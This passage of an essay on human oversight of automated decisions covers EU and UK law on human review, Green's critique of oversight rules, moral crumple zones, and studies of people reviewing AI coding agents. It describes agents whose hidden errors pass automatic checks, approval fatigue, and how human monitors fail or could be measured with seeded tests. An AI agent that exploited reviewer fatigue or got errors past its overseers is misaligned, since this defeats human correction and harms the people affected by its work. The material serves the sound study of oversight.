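| Epistemic access | The screen shows the recommendation but no longer the applicant's documents | An officer with authority to override |
| Self-control | The officer works through the whole day's queue without a break | A trained officer at the desk |
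| Fitting intentions | The officer has a daily target and must write a report on every override | A written policy that encourages overrides |

Fitting intentions are the hardest to inspect, and well-meant rules can undermine them. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may make them more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must report every override may let a doubtful result stand if they can't easily justify changing it. Conflicting duties have a similar effect. A hiring manager who must find the strongest candidates and also correct the software's unfairness may see the second task as an obstacle to the first.

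Tedium can also wear down a willing overseer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. A rule that requires people to check every case may therefore produce worse oversight than one that lets them choose which to check. Radiologists' results under selective review also suggest this.

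### What the law counts as compliance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

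The hypothetical bank could meet most of these requirements with an override button, a training course and a warning about automation bias. Article 14 concerns what the overseer is *able* to do, so the bank need not show that its officer has ever caught an error. A court might still decide that nobody can effectively oversee 1,000 loans a day. Sterz and colleagues read the word "effectively" as setting a minimum standard, but say the article doesn't define that standard well enough. The article names a stop button but is vague about what the overseer must understand. It also doesn't mention the system's inputs, so an officer could interpret a score correctly and still not notice that someone had mistyped the applicant's income.

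The Act is stricter about one use, identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This restores the second watcher, and the separate checks make it less likely that one person will simply follow the other.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days beforehand to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards before they had to comply. Those standards will matter because a company that follows them will be presumed to have complied.

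The General Data Protection Regulation already applies, and its Article 22 limits "solely" automated decisions. Regulators and courts have applied these limits more broadly than a literal reading would, which would exclude the bank because the loan officer confirms each decision. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than token. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court held that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated means, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic role.

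The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, both companies could avoid Article 22, the agency because it made no loans and the lender because an employee signed the refusal.

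Under this ruling, a human's influence on the outcome matters more than their presence. The hypothetical bank would probably fail the test, since its officer has followed every recommendation for a year. It could still use the software lawfully if the automated decision was necessary for a contract, if a law authorized it, or if the applicant explicitly consented. The applicant would have a right to human intervention if the bank relied on contract or consent.

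Britain kept this system after leaving the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company may now make important decisions automatically on almost any ordinary legal ground, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can specify what that phrase covers.

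British law thus has a stricter test for what counts as human involvement but makes it easier to decide without any. The bank could dismiss its loan officer, admit that the software decides, and offer human review to applicants who object, instead of having a person approve each decision in advance. If the officer was catching no mistakes, applicants would lose little, and they would be told clearly that a machine made the decision. But the figures on content moderation suggest that few people affected by a wrong decision complain, and someone who receives a loan at too high a rate may never suspect a mistake.

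### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can be worse than useless. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. His argument runs:

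1. Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid.
2. Policies allow this on condition that a human oversees the algorithm.
3. People cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors.
4. The condition therefore leaves most of the harm in place.
5. It also reassures officials and the public, who accept algorithms they would otherwise have rejected.
6. When something goes wrong, leaders and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to be overseeing the algorithm.

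*Conclusion:* oversight rules legitimize flawed systems without correcting them.

Much of the evidence for premise 3 comes from policing and the courts. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges overruled risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output do not reliably help people oversee it, and can make them trust wrong advice more.

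Overrides can also do harm because the officer is less accurate than the software. Suppose the bank's software is wrong about 50 loans in 1,000, the officer would be wrong about 100, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the officer will be right 45 times and wrong 95 times. An officer who overrides the software at every disagreement therefore doubles the number of errors, from 50 to 100.

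A person who is less accurate than a machine can still reduce its errors by overriding it only when sure. If the officer is sure in 27 of the 45 disagreements where the officer is right and 19 of the 95 where the officer is wrong, errors fall from 50 to 42. Oversight then depends on whether people can tell when they are right, which is more likely when they have information the machine lacks. Danish radiologists found cancers in low-risk mammograms partly by looking at earlier images the software did not use. Green himself cites a case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it is a sensible starting assumption for anyone who has not tested their own overseers.

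Green's main example of premise 5 is a 2016 case in which Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the program as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of its weaknesses. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this self-defeating, because a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences. A defender of the court could answer that a score may properly tip a close case as long as it doesn't decide the case alone. But judges would then need to be able to limit the score's influence, and experiments suggest that risk scores make people give more weight to risk without realizing it.

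Premise 5 is harder to test than premise 3 because it concerns what governments would have done without the rule. A court that could not rely on judges' discretion might have banned COMPAS or allowed it without any safeguard. Green shows that officials use human oversight to defend algorithms, but he does not compare places that have oversight rules with similar places that don't. If governments would adopt the systems anyway, weak oversight is better than none unless it does more harm than good.

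Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to test its planned oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. For a decision that needs little discretion and an algorithm that has proved trustworthy, he accepts that the machine should do most of the deciding. Such experiments were missing from most of the cases examined so far, where organizations changed the human's role before measuring how well people performed it. Approval by an elected body can also become a formality if councilors sign reports they have not read.

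### The moral crumple zone

Premise 6 describes what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, observed in several well-known accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation even if that person had little control over the system.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They made the accident worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

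The crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots failed to recognize a stall, shows how rules can place the blame on pilots. For certification purposes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be judged to have failed. Elish notes that American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though the automation does most of the flying.

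The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a computerized radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first one, by which time investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. After the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, video of the operator looking down appeared within days, and the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

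Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often it applies. An operator may also deserve some of the blame. Uber had removed its test driver's colleague and disabled the car's own emergency brakes, but the driver was looking at a phone, which was within her control.

The four conditions help separate fair blame from unfair blame. If the loan officer cannot see the documents or has no time to read them, the officer is not morally responsible for the bank's errors, whatever the job description says. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash than those who had a choice. An employer may therefore be wrong to expect such people to feel responsible and so be careful. The law can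 at least avoid punishing such people, as Britain does by giving users of self-driving cars immunity for the way the car drives.

### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little human involvement. Users often approve each action at first but later look only at the finished work. This can happen even if no regulator relaxes a rule, because users can click "approve" without reading.

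Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this kind of oversight in 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a message pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a hidden error and passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

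Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. Yet in 65 of the 71 they did something beyond the required check, such as running the code or asking the agent to review it. These extra efforts failed at different points:

| What happened in the 71 tasks with a hidden error | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
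| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Recognized and fixed it through targeted checks | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

In one task, an agent wrote a program to total a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A manager who counted how often people tested the code would have found frequent testing whether or not those tests could reveal the error.

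Asking participants whether they had succeeded would have revealed few of the failures. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden errors, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

Scrutiny also changed from task to task. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have restored their trust, but the second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

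The results from the second half of the experiment are more hopeful. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks no more often than before, but were more likely to recognize the error when they did. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Feedback also helped in Mackworth's clock experiments, but real users of coding agents seldom get it promptly, because a hidden error may surface months later or never.

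The experiment could overstate or understate how well people ordinarily oversee an agent. Four of the six tasks contained errors, far more than a good agent would produce, which should have made participants suspicious. But they were working on unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and one said the tasks did not seem important enough to deserve more effort.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the more pessimistic argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can review them, and it asks for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading the requests. While the agent works, users get less practice at the reasoning they need to judge it. If developers then train new agents on these careless approvals, those agents may learn to repeat the behavior that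 users should have stopped.

Approval fatigue is the best-supported part of the argument, and it closely resembles complacency among people using older automated systems. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues present a position paper rather than an experiment, and some of the research they cite concerns people who use AI to write essays, not people who supervise it. The colonoscopy studies found mixed evidence of deskilling. *Looks Fine to Me* found no difference in how well frequent and infrequent users of AI agents fixed hidden errors, but its sample of 36 participants was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

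The proposed remedies make sense whether or not the damage is permanent. Developers could make the agent pause at important decisions and help the user catch up on what it has done. These pauses would have to be few, because interrupting the user at every step would bring back the fatigue. Employers could rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue and set aside time for them to work unaided.

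### A perfect machine or an absent reviewer

The loan officer has not overridden the software in a year. Either the software makes no mistakes, or the officer does not catch them. The number of errors corrected is roughly

corrections = *N* × *e* × *d*

where *N* is the number of cases, *e* the machine's error rate and *d* the share of errors that the reviewer detects. The bank knows *N* and the number of corrections, which is zero. That tells it only that *e* or *d* is very small.

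A *seeded test* separates them. The bank secretly adds 50 invented applications for which it knows the software's recommendation is wrong, and counts how many the officer catches. If the officer catches none, then by the rule of three used earlier, the detection rate is probably no higher than 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, and a record of zero overrides is weak evidence that the software is accurate. If the officer catches 40 but still finds no errors in 10,000 real applications, the software probably makes fewer than about four errors per 10,000.

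Seeding also shows what a higher override rate means. Suppose the officer correctly overrides the software in 60 of 10,000 real cases:

| Seeded errors caught | Real errors corrected | Estimated real errors | Estimated errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 (80%) | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 | 300 | 240 |

The override rate is 0.6% in both rows, but the second officer misses 16 times as many errors. Regulators who treat a low override rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, as some European guidance suggests, could therefore misjudge both officers and encourage pointless overrides. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases and an officer overrides 5% at random to look attentive, about 99 of every 100 overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

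Time per case is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too fast to be real. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a quick check of billing codes, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A longer time is much weaker evidence that a review was careful, because the reviewer may be tired, confused or doing something else. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the difference is presumably time spent on the repair.

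Airports have long used seeded tests called threat image projection, which add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots the picture presses a button and immediately learns that it was a test. In 2016, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analyzed four months of these results. Screeners detected fewer of the false threats during long shifts with many bags per minute, and the decline appeared within the first ten minutes of these shifts. An airport could not have discovered this by checking only that its screeners were present and trained.

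Seeded tests may also improve the performance they measure. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The group later tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who also detected threats better when threats were common. After a short session with frequent threats and feedback, they still did better when threats became rare again. Regular seeding could therefore help keep the loan officer alert as well as check whether the officer is looking.

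The results of a seeded test depend on how realistic the planted errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the hidden errors in one task and 8% in another, so an employer could produce almost any score by choosing easier or harder tests. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted errors. And a test can't include errors nobody has thought of, which may be the worst failures of a new system.

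Testing one part of a system can also give false confidence about the rest. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers' bodies, so they don't contradict better results on projected images. They show why an organization should sometimes test the entire process without telling the staff.

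Premise 5 is therefore right about organizations that inspect only their paperwork, but an organization can detect the loss by seeding false cases. Seeding is harder where a false case could do harm. A bank must withdraw its invented loan applications before it pays out any money, and nobody can safely create a real emergency to test a driver on a motorway. Seeding takes little time in office work. The loan officer would need about 21 minutes to review fifty seeded applications, but neither the AI Act nor European or British data protection law specifically requires the bank to try it.
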